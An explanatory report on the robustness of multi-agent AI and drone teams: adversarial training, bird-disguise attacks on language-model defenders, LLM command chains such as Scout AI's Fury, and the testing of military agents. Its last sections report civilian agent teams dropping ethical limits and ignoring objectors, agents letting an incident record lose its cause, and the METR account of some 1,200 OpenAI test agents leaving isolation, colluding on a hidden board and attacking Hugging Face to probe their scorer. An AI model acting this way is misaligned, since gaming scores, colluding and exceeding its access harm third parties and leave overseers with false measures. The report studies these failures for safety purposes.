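Designers can also attack the team during training, so that its members learn to cope. Lee and colleagues compared several ways of doing this, all starting from the same trained team. In RARL, the attacker adapts to the team. ROMANCE uses a varied set of attackers, and the researchers' own method, WALL, trains the team against the Wolfpack attack. The average win rates over the six maps, in per cent, were:

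| Attacks during training | No attack | Random interference | Attacks on single units | Wolfpack attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.7 | 78.6 | 69.6 | 39.4 |
| Random interference | 99.3 | 89.4 | 76.9 | 63.5 |
| RARL | 92.5 | 78.0 | 77.9 | 52.5 |
| ROMANCE | 97.0 | 87.8 | 87.5 | 59.1 |
| WALL | 99.4 | 95.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 |

The methods reduced normal performance by between 0 and 6.2 percentage points. RARL's performance fell most on one map, where it won 84.0% of battles without an attack, compared with 99.1% for the ordinary team, although its results there varied widely between training runs. WALL did not measurably reduce performance, and its units learned to back up and protect a teammate under attack.

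Win rates may understate the drawbacks, because a team that already wins 99% of its battles has little room to improve, and a narrow win counts as much as an easy one. A drone that stays close enough to cover its partner cannot also search a distant sector, which would be a problem for a commander with a long riverbank to watch.

*Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization* (2026) also finds that robust training need not reduce a team's normal performance and sometimes improves it. The paper attributes this to planning for errors, which also helps agents that can observe only part of the situation. But in StarCraft battles with noisy observations, the win rate first rose and then fell as the researchers demanded more robustness.

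Practice against one attack may not prepare a team for another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports 82,620 experiments with 13 kinds of disturbance in simulations of robot hands, drone swarms, traffic lights and power grids. A team that withstood disturbed actions could still fail when its observations were disturbed, and one that withstood small disturbances to every agent could fail under a large disturbance to a single agent. Teams that performed well under normal conditions also tended to withstand mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances became more severe.

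Researchers disagree about whether EIR-MAPPO, a method that models cooperation as a game with hidden information about which teammates are corrupted, protects against altered observations. *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023), which introduced the method, reports that teams trained against hostile actions also withstood altered observations they had not encountered in training. It argues that a false observation does harm only by changing what an agent does. Li and colleagues, however, cite EIR-MAPPO as an example of a method that handles hostile actions but remains vulnerable to altered observations. A buyer should therefore want separate tests against hostile actions and altered observations.

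Li and colleagues also measured recovery, which is how well a team performs after a disturbance ends and leaves it in a bad position. Some teams coped well during a disturbance but recovered poorly, and others did the reverse. A drone test that ends when the false signal stops would not measure recovery.

The U.S. Air Force has asked for planning software for a swarm of 200 drones that would express the commander's intent as a utility function and account for an opponent that adapts. *UC-PSRO* (2026), a response to that request, trained one swarm policy against an adapting opponent and another against a fixed script, then trained a new opponent to exploit each policy. At the training budget used, it found no clear difference in how exploitable the two policies were, so training against an adapting opponent does not guarantee protection.

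### When every member is deceived alike

All these defences assume that most of the group is sound. If a decoy leads all five drones to report a gun in the same wrong place, no report is extreme, so resilient consensus has nothing to discard. Its guarantee that the result lies within the range of the honest reports still holds, but those reports are wrong. The Byzantine generals' method would lead the drones to agree unanimously to attack the decoy, and every signature would be valid. Team training that has taught sound members to compensate for a deceived one also fails, because no sound member is left.

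A majority vote does not protect against a shared error, as with the matching Patriot alarms near Karbala. If each of five drones independently has a 20% chance of mistaking a decoy for a gun, the majority will be wrong about 6% of the time. If they run the same software on similar images and always err together, the majority will be wrong 20% of the time.

Ullah and colleagues produced a shared error of this kind. They showed the defenders' language models pictures of intruders disguised as birds, using photographs of real drones built from preserved birds. Each team used one model throughout. With the stronger model, the results over five runs were:

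| Stronger model | Intruders destroyed, no disguise | With disguise | With disguise and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders using an auction | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 14 of 20 |
| Central commander | 14 of 20 | 2 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The auction kept defenders from choosing the same task, but it couldn't help when their models assigned the intruders no value as targets. A one-sentence warning in the models' instructions said that some intruders might be disguised as birds. The warning helped the low-cost model much less, and under a central commander that model still left 42% of the disguised intruders without a pursuer.

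Five runs is a small sample, and the pictures were reference photographs rather than views from a moving drone. The models also received each object's speed, which the disguise didn't change, and the intruders often flew faster than any bird. When speed and appearance conflict, a separate check on speed could expose a disguise that nobody had predicted, whereas a warning works only if someone already knows the trick.

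### Imani and Lan on adaptive attackers

Imani and Lan (2026), in *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy*, argue that designers of drone groups prepare for random faults when they should prepare for deliberate attacks. Decentralised groups absorb random faults well because errors in different places tend to cancel out and the drones can replan, but an enemy with its own AI could choose errors that add up.

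The argument starts from the fact that no drone in the group has complete information. The drones act together only because their separate beliefs and commitments are compatible, for example about which drone has which target. Because sensors are noisy and messages go missing, they have to tolerate small discrepancies. An attacker can introduce falsehoods small enough to be tolerated and time them for when coordination matters most, such as during a handover between drones or a change of plan. If the drones also learn from the results of their actions, false feedback makes the discrepancies grow. The group may then suddenly stop working together even though no component has failed.

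Imani and Lan's four-page position paper offers no experiment, simulation or documented case to support this claim. The StarCraft results support part of it, since the Wolfpack attack's selective timing and targeting did far more harm than random interference. But that attack overrode the units' actions, so it did not show that a series of small, plausible falsehoods could go unnoticed and build up to a collapse, which is the more worrying part of the claim.

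They propose verifying "coordination invariants", properties of the whole group that should hold throughout a mission, instead of certifying drones one at a time. They don't give a worked example, but one candidate would be that no two drones are committed to the same target. A monitor that could reach all the drones could check this. It would catch the crowding that follows a lost link, but it would not flag five drones that had each chosen a different inflatable gun.

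## Language models that command smaller models

In most of the groups described so far, agents exchanged numbers such as bids, positions and strike times, but some newer systems exchange sentences. A large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, reads an order in plain English, writes a plan and sends written tasks to other models. The staff no longer have to turn the commander's intent into a formula before each mission. But every model in the chain has to interpret the instructions it receives, and can get them wrong.

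### From a typed order to a strike

On 18 February 2026 the Californian startup Scout AI released a film of such a system, called Fury, directing a ground vehicle and several drones. The company says the demonstration used real hardware in realistic terrain, with no scripted control (Scout AI, 2026). Jacobs, relaying a WIRED report in *AI agents push battlefield autonomy closer to reality in military tests*, writes that a drone carrying an explosive charge destroyed the target, an unarmed truck. The company expects Fury to need at least another year of development before it is ready for use. Almost everything public about the test comes from the company, either directly or through interviews.

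Suppose the commander at the river types an order to destroy a blue truck at the edge of the village, because it carries the radio that directs the enemy's guns. The order is invented, but the steps below come from the published accounts.

A model with more than 100 billion parameters reads the order first. (Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and their number is a rough measure of a model's size.) The model has to decide where to search, how many drones to send and what counts as destroying the truck. Its plan may leave out the purpose of the order. If the plan mentions the blue truck but not the radio, and the enemy moves the radio to a white van, no model further down can work out that the target has changed. The plan may also leave out the village, which the commander assumed everyone would spare.

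Scout AI says that Fury submits its plan to the commander and waits for approval before executing it. This is an improvement on the drones that reported only a gun count, because the commander gets a written plan, something like Sherman's reply to Grant, and can ask why the route crosses the village. However, the commander approves only the plan, which other models must then carry out.

Once the commander approves, Fury writes a task in ordinary language for each vehicle, and a smaller model on board, with about 10 billion parameters, interprets it. The attack drone's model has to match the words "blue truck" to what its camera picks up. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* reports that the company designed Fury to rely mainly on cameras. Dusk or dust could therefore make a blue truck look grey, and a second blue truck would make the description ambiguous. The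 large model can also drop a condition when it shortens the plan into a task. If the plan tells the drone to wait while people are near the truck and the task leaves that out, the drone's model has no way to recover that instruction.

The next step turns sentences into commands that a machine can execute. Accounts differ on which model does this. Jacobs says the models on the vehicles send commands to the driving and flight systems. Scout AI says the orchestrator reads each vehicle's documentation and writes instructions in JSON, a text format with named fields such as speed and altitude. In either case, any part of an order that has no matching field can be lost. "Keep away from the houses" has to be converted into a list of waypoints or a boundary, and some vehicles may not accept boundaries. A number can also be valid for its field but wrong. For example, if a drone should fly 250 metres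 above ground that is itself 200 metres above sea level, and the model enters 250 metres above sea level, the drone will fly only 50 metres above the ground.

The existing flight and drive controls interpret the least. They keep the vehicle stable and steer it to the point they receive, so if that point is the wrong truck, even an excellent controller will take the vehicle accurately to it.

Fury itself then assesses the damage. If the drone has hit the wrong blue truck, Fury may correctly report that a blue truck is burning. Checking whether the enemy's guns are still being directed by radio would be more useful, because it would test whether the strike achieved the commander's purpose rather than whether it matched the wording of the order.

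### Approval before the mission or before the strike

Scout AI says that Fury keeps a human operator "in the loop for supervision". Jacobs reports that the system carried out the strike without real-time human intervention, and Defence Blog's *Scout AI raises $100M to build AI brain for unmanned warfare* calls the demonstration "fully autonomous". All three descriptions could be true if the commander approved the plan and then watched. But Scout AI says that once one drone had identified the target, Fury redirected the others, changed their tasks and sequenced the next actions. The company mentions no second approval for either the new tasks or the strike.

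A commander who approves a plan can catch only the mistakes made up to that point. Suppose an order is translated three times, from order to plan, from plan to task and from task to machine commands, and each translation has an independent 2% chance of a serious error. Without any approval, 5.9% of missions contain at least one. If the commander catches nine out of ten errors in the plan, the figure falls only to 4.2%, because the other two translations happen afterwards. A second check just before the strike that caught nine out of ten of the remaining errors would reduce it to 0.4%. These rates are made up, but the relative difference between the two checks would be similar for any small, equal rates.

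The second check needs a working communications link. The company says that Fury can work with degraded communications, but its description of the demonstration mentions no jamming, decoys or similar vehicles near the target. The film is therefore weak evidence of how well Fury preserves an order's meaning when something goes wrong.

The wording of the order also affects how the Pentagon's directive would classify such a strike. An order to destroy any blue truck, rather than a specific truck the commander has picked out, would let the drones choose the target, as may have happened with the pop-up target in the Golden Horde tests.

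Fury's makers say it enforces limits on timing, priorities and authority, and operates under defined rules of engagement. How it enforces them matters, because a rule in separate software can block a command whatever the model concludes, whereas the model has to interpret a rule in its written instructions, just as it interprets the order. Michael Horowitz, the former official who oversaw the 2023 directive, thinks the United States needs to develop such systems to stay competitive. He also told WIRED that their reliability is hard to verify, given that civilian versions sometimes fail at tasks as simple as online shopping.

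### Agent Network

The Pentagon's own agent project, Agent Network, launched in June 2026, only advises commanders. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the agents continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) The department says Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and promises rigorous testing and oversight.

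The project's stated scope was broader in January, when the department announced it as part of its AI strategy. Defense One (2026) quotes a description that ran "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to attacking it. The description doesn't specify which steps a machine would take, but it covers more than presenting options.

Advice and action can also be very close together in practice. Agent Network builds on work by Palantir, the company behind the Pentagon's Maven Smart System. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that a Maven user can select a target that AI has detected, compare the available weapons and order the strike in the same interface. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, told Congress in May that Maven and a related data platform had helped U.S. forces strike more than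 13,000 targets within weeks (Stanley, 2026). Over ten weeks, that would be about one target every eight minutes, day and night.

An adviser can also depart from the commander's intent without giving an order. Agents that choose which databases to search partly determine what the commander finds out. Suppose they offer three ways to destroy the guns at the river but don't mention that the force could avoid them by crossing upstream. The commander can reject all three plans but may never consider the crossing.

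Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* reports a theoretical doubt raised by Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. A language model performs a limited amount of computation for each token, the small unit of text it reads and writes. Sikka argues that a model cannot reliably complete a task correctly if the task needs more computation than its tokens allow. Assigning many weapons to many targets could be such a task. The argument applies less to an agent that can pass the calculation to an ordinary assignment program, although the agent must still describe the problem correctly.

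The number of agents is a more immediate worry. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme told Defense One that many Pentagon offices were starting to deploy agents, that tracking their performance was a major challenge, and that governing them all would be nearly impossible.

### Test results and fielded behaviour

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They compared what each method assumes about a system with what agents do. They ran no experiments, so their conclusions rest on reasoning about published methods, and they acknowledge that classified programmes may already have better methods.

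Richard and colleagues separate a claim about a system, the evidence from tests, and the argument that links the two. For example, the claim might be that Fury will spare the village, and the evidence might be fifty clean runs on a test range. The argument would then need to be a good reason to treat behaviour on the range as a guide to behaviour at the river, and they think this is the weakest part of the case for an agent.

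One reason is that test designers save effort by grouping similar cases and trying one from each group. Suppose an agent proposes two transfers. One moves a repair unit between rear areas, and the other removes the unit protecting the main attack an hour before the attack begins. Both reassign a unit, so a tester might put them in one group and try only the first.

Memory causes a different problem. An agent that tracks ships and aircraft near a naval task group may pass its own guesses to the next watch along with real observations. The new officer can't tell them apart, and the agent's behaviour now depends on those guesses. Current practice doesn't call for a new test because the agent's software hasn't changed.

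Agents can therefore fail a commander even when their components passed every test. Richard and colleagues illustrate this with two invented scenarios.

### Three valid plans that don't fit together

In the first scenario, commanders give a planning system the objective of a campaign. An orchestrator assigns supply to one sub-agent, strikes to another and reconnaissance to a third, then combines their answers into a single plan. The system keeps a record of earlier sessions. As the enemy moves, the weather changes and new intelligence arrives, it revises its options without waiting for instructions.

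Each sub-agent returns a sound plan for its own part of the problem. The supply plan is feasible, the strikes make sense and the reconnaissance covers the right places. But the three plans may assume different timetables and positions for the commander's forces. Testing each sub-agent separately cannot reveal such a contradiction, which arises only when the orchestrator combines the plans.

At the river, the supply plan might schedule the brigade's crossing for Thursday, when its fuel arrives. The strike plan is to destroy the guns on Tuesday night so that the brigade can cross at dawn on Wednesday. The reconnaissance plan keeps every drone over the road to the garrison until Wednesday evening. The strike then has no drones, and even with them, the enemy would have a day to bring up more guns before the brigade had the fuel to cross.

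In a human staff, the supply officer and the strike planner would probably have discovered this conflict when they talked. The orchestrator replaces those conversations, which removes a check that people may not have recognised as one. It could also combine the three plans into fluent prose that hides the conflict.

The sub-agents could all have the goal of getting the brigade across and still produce these plans, so a common objective would not be enough. One remedy is to make each sub-agent state its dates, force positions and equipment in fixed fields, and have a simple program compare them. The program would catch the clash between Tuesday and Thursday, but it would miss any assumption that has no field, such as whether the bridge can still carry tanks. Richard and colleagues see the same limit in proposals for separate agents to check each handover, since those agents can reject a malformed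 message but may accept a well-formed one with the wrong content.

They therefore want testers to test all the connected agents as one system. Testers would run the same scenarios with the agents connected in different ways, plant known errors at particular handovers and trace how far those errors spread. If a sub-agent were added or replaced, the entire system would need to be approved again, even if the new sub-agent had passed its own tests.

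Richard and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt that gives some support to this caution. Two models each gave unsafe outputs less than 3% of the time when attacked alone, but an attacker who combined them succeeded 43% of the time. The result shows that models that are safe separately can be unsafe together, but it is weak evidence of how often a military team would fail by accident, because the attacker combined the models in order to cause harm.

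### New intelligence or misread intent

In the second scenario, a system coordinates several levels of command. It turns strategic direction into guidance for the levels below, moves resources between them and reports important local developments to senior commanders. Sub-agents at each level exchange summaries in ordinary language. When the situation changes, the system adjusts priorities without being asked.

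When the commanding model changes the order of priorities, it may be responding correctly to new intelligence, as it was designed to, or it may have misread the commander's intent and be pursuing the wrong objective. It sends the same orders in either case, so the commander cannot tell which has happened. The levels below then change their own tasks in response, and the uncertainty spreads down the chain of command.

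For example, the system might move the drones from the guns at the bridge to a road ten kilometres away. It might do this because a report has placed enemy tanks on that road, close enough to reach the crossing by dawn. Or several rounds of summaries may have changed "open the crossing" into "keep the enemy away from the crossing". Following the changed order would keep the road well defended but leave the brigade stuck on its own side of the river.

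Richard and colleagues find no established test that separates sensible adaptation from objective drift. They suggest recording which memories, sources and tools an agent used, then replaying the decision with some of them changed. For example, a tester could remove the report about the tanks. If the system still sent the drones to the road, the report didn't cause the change.

If the change disappeared, the agent might still have misread the intent, because an agent whose goal was to keep the enemy away would react to the tanks too. The tester could then leave the report in and alter the commander's purpose, for instance by making the crossing a feint that the brigade will abandon before dawn. An agent that follows the purpose should stop responding to the tanks, whereas one that follows the distorted version would probably keep the drones on the road. This tests understanding better than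 asking the agent to explain itself, since it could give a convincing explanation for either decision.

Such replays need thorough records, which few deployed systems keep, and they reproduce only what was recorded. A commander in the middle of a battle has no time to run them, so they are most useful before deployment and after an incident.

### Claims that tests can support

Richard and colleagues still see a use for testing. They think testers should give up broad claims such as "this system supports the commander's intent" and try to establish narrower ones, provided that the methods mature.

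A bounded mission is the easiest case to understand. A tester might try to show that an agent can plan routes for cargo drones in one valley, in specified weather and with a specified set of tools. Makers of self-driving cars already define the roads, weather and speeds for which they design a vehicle. This method is harder to apply in war because an enemy has a strong incentive to push the agent outside those limits.

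Within that boundary, designers can add executable constraints, which are rules that a separate program checks before an action takes effect. For example, the program could block any weapon release within 300 metres of the village. This is runtime assurance for an agent's commands. Like the monitors on aircraft, the program can't check whether an action serves the mission's purpose.

Testers can also measure run-to-run variation by giving the system the same task many times, with the same model, settings, tools and starting memory, and recording its steps and results. Two staffs who give a planning agent identical information may receive different plans, and a commander should know how different they are likely to be. Later behaviour outside the measured range would be a warning sign.

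Testers need many more runs when the acceptable risk is small. To show with 95% confidence that an agent breaks a rule in fewer than 1% of runs, they need 299 independent runs without a violation. That result applies only to the task and starting memory tested. Variation between runs can also hide differences between designs. A 2026 study by Kaliyev and Maryanskyy, which Richard and colleagues cite, found that the reported effects of seven out of ten recent methods for coordinating agents were smaller than the normal variation between runs.

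Judging an agent's steps matters because it can reach a good result by a dangerous route. Nobody can read thousands of records by hand, so testers sometimes use another language model as the judge. Khalifa and colleagues found that rewriting an agent's stated reasoning while leaving its actions unchanged raised such judges' false-positive rates by up to 90%. Richard and colleagues would therefore use model judges to find cases worth examining, rather than to certify a system.

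Even good evidence goes out of date as an agent accumulates memory. One suggestion is to keep a frozen copy of the system as approved, give it a sample of the working system's inputs, and compare the two. When they diverge too far, someone with the authority to withdraw the system has to decide whether to retest it. Nobody yet knows how much divergence should trigger that decision. The divergence may also be an improvement, since the frozen copy has no memory of events after its approval.

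The paper barely assesses human supervision, a serious gap given how much the Pentagon relies on it. It does give the example of a system that proposes so many task changes that officers approve nearly all of them out of habit. Measuring how often officers reject proposals, and why, would be a start. A low rejection rate alone could mean either that the advice is excellent or that officers are not reading it.

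### Agents as subordinates

Some officers want to go beyond testing agents and command them as they would people. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, Nichols (2026), a U.S. Air Force major who works in cyber operations, argues that links will fail in a serious war, and that an agent that depends on a distant data centre or constant approval will be useless when they do. Armies already know how to prepare subordinates to lose contact. They qualify them on the mission's tasks, explain the intent and the limits, watch how they perform when cut off, and extend trust accordingly.

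Nichols also thinks command would make responsibility clearer. An agent has no career to lose and the law cannot punish it, so the commander has to take responsibility for everything it does, including the tasks it creates for other agents. He would require units to record model versions, orders, agent taskings and human interventions. This seems the best part of his proposal, because otherwise everyone could avoid blame by saying "the system recommended it".

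He has little evidence, as he more or less admits. Since 2023 he has run agents on computers in his basement to search for underpriced AI hardware, and nobody audits the results. He doesn't claim that this experience would carry over to combat. He proposes that about six officers each lead a unit of agents and ten people for a year. The units would start with intelligence and cyber operations and would not use kinetic force.

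In *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, Annett and Giordano (2025) argue that autonomous agents should not be the main drivers of military command, because military operations need predictability and accountability. An AI system can exceed the commander's intent by doing something that nobody programmed or anticipated, and they call this "insubordination by algorithm". Annett and Giordano both work at the National Defense University, but the essay gives their personal views.

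They don't think better explanations would solve this. A log may show which data led to a strike, but accountability also requires a moral reason for it. They argue that current systems cannot weigh alternatives or other people's suffering as a person can. They also fear that fast agents on opposing sides could react to each other and escalate before any commander understood what was happening. They want AI to support human judgment within clear limits.

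Their objection is strong against an agent that invents its own purpose, but weaker against one that finds an unexpected way to serve the commander's. The paratroopers in Sicily also did things nobody had planned. Human judgment is of limited help when the link is down or when an officer has about a minute to decide, as the Patriot crew did.

In *Synthesized Command & Control*, Annett and Giordano propose building the commander's intent, operational limits and other controls into the system so that they apply continuously, instead of relying on occasional human intervention. A fuller description in Breaking Defense (2026) represents an agent's behaviour as a spectrum of frequencies. Intent and policy limits belong at the low end because they change slowly, while responses to events change fast.

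That is a reasonable way to stop an agent from revising its purpose every few minutes, but the speed of a change doesn't show whether it is right. A system that guarded only against sudden changes could block a commander's change to the objective, which may have to take effect at once. It could also miss a gradual error, such as when the orchestrator lost the condition about keeping the bridge intact over several rewrites.

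A deeper difficulty with Nichols's proposal is that qualification covers only tasks that somebody thought to test, while initiative matters most in situations that nobody foresaw. His own example shows how hard it is to predict performance on untested tasks from results on tested ones. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in all six attempts at a robotics task that would take a person 30 hours, but failed twice at a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. An officer who can do the harder job can usually do the easier one, but a commander can't safely assume that about a model. Nichols would revalidate agents after retraining, but accumulated memory can change them without retraining.

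Both sides keep a human responsible, and neither proposes giving agents control of lethal force now. They disagree about whether an agent should act on its own reading of the commander's intent when its order no longer fits the situation and it can't reach anyone.

An experiment could narrow that disagreement. A commander would write an intent statement, and officers and agents would receive the same orders. The researchers would then cut communications and change the situation. In some trials the order would no longer serve its purpose, while in others departing from it would look attractive but do harm. The commander would judge each response without knowing whether a person or a machine had chosen it. The officers' results are essential for comparison because Shattuck and Woods found that officers often miss the intent too.

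Nichols's approach would look much stronger if agents' qualification scores predicted how well they handled situations outside the tests. Annett and Giordano would have the better case if agents with similar scores behaved very differently, or if the agents' worst departures from the commander's intent were far more harmful than the officers'. Measured failures in civilian agent teams offer some guidance, but those teams were not working under a commander's intent statement.

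The result may also depend on what the agent is allowed to do. Let w be the share of situations in which leaving the order is right, h the chance that the agent leaves it when it should, and f the chance that it does so when it shouldn't. If a correct departure gains b and a wrong one costs c, allowing departures is worthwhile when

w × h × b > (1 − w) × f × c

If w is 0.2, h is 0.8 and f is 0.1, the agent should have this freedom when a wrong departure does less than twice as much harm as a correct one does good. A scout drone might well meet that condition, because flying to the wrong road wastes some battery. If the drone is armed and a wrong strike does ten times as much harm as a correct one does good, f would have to be below 0.02. So mission command could suit an agent when it flies a scout drone but not when it flies an armed one.

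An average error rate is not enough for this decision. Nichols points out that agents running the same model can fail together, like drones that all fall for the same decoy. An error rate of 2% could then mean that in one situation out of fifty, every copy wrongly departs from its order at the same time.

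## Civilian agent teams that departed from instructions

Armed forces rarely publish tests of language-model teams. Scout AI's film shows one strike that worked, and Richard and colleagues had to illustrate their argument with invented scenarios. Most of the evidence of how such teams fail therefore comes from civilian teams, such as those that write software or business plans. Their developers sometimes publish failures and let outsiders examine the records. For each failure, a military designer needs to know whether the cause was a wrong objective, missing information or the spread of one agent's behaviour to others (contagion).

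*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) classifies the failures in 1,642 records of agent teams built with seven software frameworks. It attributes 32.3% of the failures to misalignment between agents, which covers cases where one agent loses track of what another knows, intends or is responsible for. Another 44.2% came from system design, including specifications, and 23.5% from poor checking of results. These are shares of failures, so they don't show how often a team fails. A language model did most of the labelling, and the teams used models that are now old.

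*ToMAS* (2026), a later paper on testing agent teams, takes these results to mean that specification and coordination problems cause more failures than weak models do. The categories can overlap. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because causes may interact, and the cases below also have mixed causes.

### Anthropic's consultancies and software teams

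Anthropic trains its Claude language models to follow a published document called a constitution. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, gave 12 tasks to a single Claude agent and to teams of agents running on the same model. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic.

In ten tasks, a consultancy had to write a business plan. Each of these tasks drew on a real case in which a US federal agency had acted against a company. In the other two, a software team had to write a program, one to recommend news articles and one to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget. In every task, the business goal was in tension with avoiding harm.

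The researchers scored success at the business goal and ethics separately, each from 0 to 1. A language model graded the plans, judging ethics by criteria adapted from the constitution. For the programs, the researchers counted the misinformation articles recommended or the sepsis cases missed. To make the comparison fairer, they told the single consultant to simulate a discussion among the team's roles and gave the single programmer extra iterations.

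One client wanted to make a bank's consumer lending more profitable. On Anthropic's blog, Shen and colleagues report that the single agent refused to target the most profitable customers, which it called predatory lending, and proposed financial health programmes instead. The team of agents proposed finding customers in low-income areas and offering them 18-month loans with automatic refinancing. The team scored 0.8 for business and 0.35 for ethics, compared with 0.1 and 1.0 for the single agent.

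The table gives the team's average score minus the single agent's, for two versions of Claude:

| Task | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | +0.55 | +0.06 | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| News recommendations | +0.09 | +0.10 | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Sepsis treatment | +0.16 | +0.01 | −0.15 | −0.01 |

Single agents refused more often than teams, and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score, but this explained only about 22% of the ethics gap in the Opus 4.1 consultancies. Human raters who didn't know which plans came from teams also gave single agents higher ethics scores, with an average of 0.72 compared with 0.38 for teams across 74 plans.

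The newer model nearly closed the gap in two settings but left it unchanged in the third, so a better model may help, but buyers can't rely on it. Shen and colleagues found no consistent gap with two OpenAI models. Single agents running GPT-4.1 already scored low on ethics, while GPT-5-mini teams often failed to format their emails correctly. The title of an earlier version, *AI Organizations Are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, made a more general claim than these results support.

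Changing the team's structure made little difference. Shen and colleagues sampled 90 consultancies of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical, some flat and some arranged around a central agent, with different mixes of roles and contacts. Hierarchies and central agents slightly lowered both scores, but the ethics score depended much more on how many agents were told to ignore ethics. Simple review steps did not close the gap. A military designer therefore has little reason to expect that changing the chain of command would fix the problem.

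### Objections that went nowhere

The records of the teams' work suggest that they did worse because a manager agent divided up the task and each sub-agent worked on its own part. Limits that the manager left out of a sub-task tended to be lost. In the consultancies, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those assigned to financial projections or web searches did not. The narrow agents ignored the objectors' emails and then left the objectors off later ones.

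In one software run, an agent proposed a method that maximised misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced method but approved the proposal without pointing out the conflict.

The objective was partly at fault, because the clients' requests rewarded profit. The narrow agents also couldn't see the whole problem. But missing information can't be the full explanation, because the objectors raised the concern and their colleagues still ignored it. Contagion is an even weaker explanation, because the narrow agents left ethics out from the start, so harmful behaviour didn't have to spread from one agent to the rest.

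It is debatable whether the team or the single agent departed from its instructions. The bank asked for more profitable lending, and the team provided it, while the single agent did something else instead. The study therefore measures whether agents still follow standing limits when work is delegated, rather than whether they do what a client wants. The military equivalents of those limits are the rules of engagement and the unstated assumption that the village should survive. If the result carries over, a commander should worry more about a team that opens the crossing without regard for the village than about one that refuses to open it.

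### An official record that lost the cause

Rohit Krishnan describes a smaller experiment in *Aligned Agents Still Build Misaligned Organisations*. He built a simulated service company with five agents, responsible for operations, finance, customers, engineering and risk. An important customer, a medical company, had an outage, partly because of a decision to withhold an approval.

The finance agent wrote that the problem concerned "release timing" and left out the decision. The engineering agent worked from that note and described only the order of the release. The operations agent then changed the repair job's status to monitoring. By the sixth round, the company's official record no longer contained the cause. It also listed the customer's service guarantee clock as stopped, although the outage had lasted long enough to trigger a credit and a review.

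Each note made sense for the role of the agent that wrote it, and at first the later agents lacked information that the earlier ones had left out. In the fifth round, all five agents received decisive evidence of what had happened, but they wrote five more reports without correcting anything. From then on, the better explanation is that each agent kept to its own job and none had the job of correcting the record. The error passed from one agent to the next through the written record rather than through pressure to conform.

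A single agent given the same scenario did not make this mistake. Krishnan suggests making one agent responsible for keeping the record accurate, but did not test this.

This is one informal experiment, and he searched for a setting that would produce the failure. In several earlier versions, the agents stayed accurate because the evidence was too clear or the prompts encouraged honesty. The experiment shows that such drift can happen, but not how often it would in a real company. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) offers some independent support. In one of its cases, later agents in a chain settled on a confident probability without checking whether earlier ones had provided real evidence.

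In one of Krishnan's failed attempts, which may be more useful to a military designer than the successful one, every agent could read the same lasting memo. The team behaved like a group editing a single note, and the drift didn't appear. The U.S. Army wants soldiers two levels down to remember the commander's intent for a similar reason. An orchestrator could attach the commander's original paragraph to every task instead of passing on its own summary. A sub-agent might still fail to act on the paragraph, but a condition such as keeping the bridge intact would stay in every written task.

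### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It gave tens of thousands of agents tasks from a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had made contact on an unauthorised message board and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and the group obtained private data. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research.

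Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into through the specified flaw. The agents began looking for a way to get a passing score anyway. METR concluded from their messages and written reasoning that the attack seemed "primarily motivated" by learning how the automated scorer worked, rather than by stealing answers.

The agents had already worked out how to produce the correct answers without doing the tasks. They mistakenly expected the scorer to check how they had obtained the answers. OpenAI had not set up such a check, so the agents could have submitted the answers and received full marks.

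The agents' underlying fault was pursuing a passing score instead of making an honest attempt at the task. Their false belief about how the scorer worked led them to pursue that score in a more harmful way. If they had known how it worked, they might have had no reason to attack Hugging Face, but OpenAI would still have got a false measure of their ability.

The attack probably grew much larger because participation spread from agent to agent. Over 90% of 533 agents already active on the board joined in. In their written reasoning, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their tasks, but cited the value of the work to the group and a wish to help their peers. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Will Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation quotes one agent's reason for continuing as "peers doing it".

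Anderson also cautions that the agents who found the board may have been unusually easy to recruit, because an agent was unlikely to find it unless it was already looking for a way to cheat. Even if OpenAI had launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the board would have been 6% of them. The 90% figure is therefore weak evidence of how an ordinary agent would respond to the same messages.

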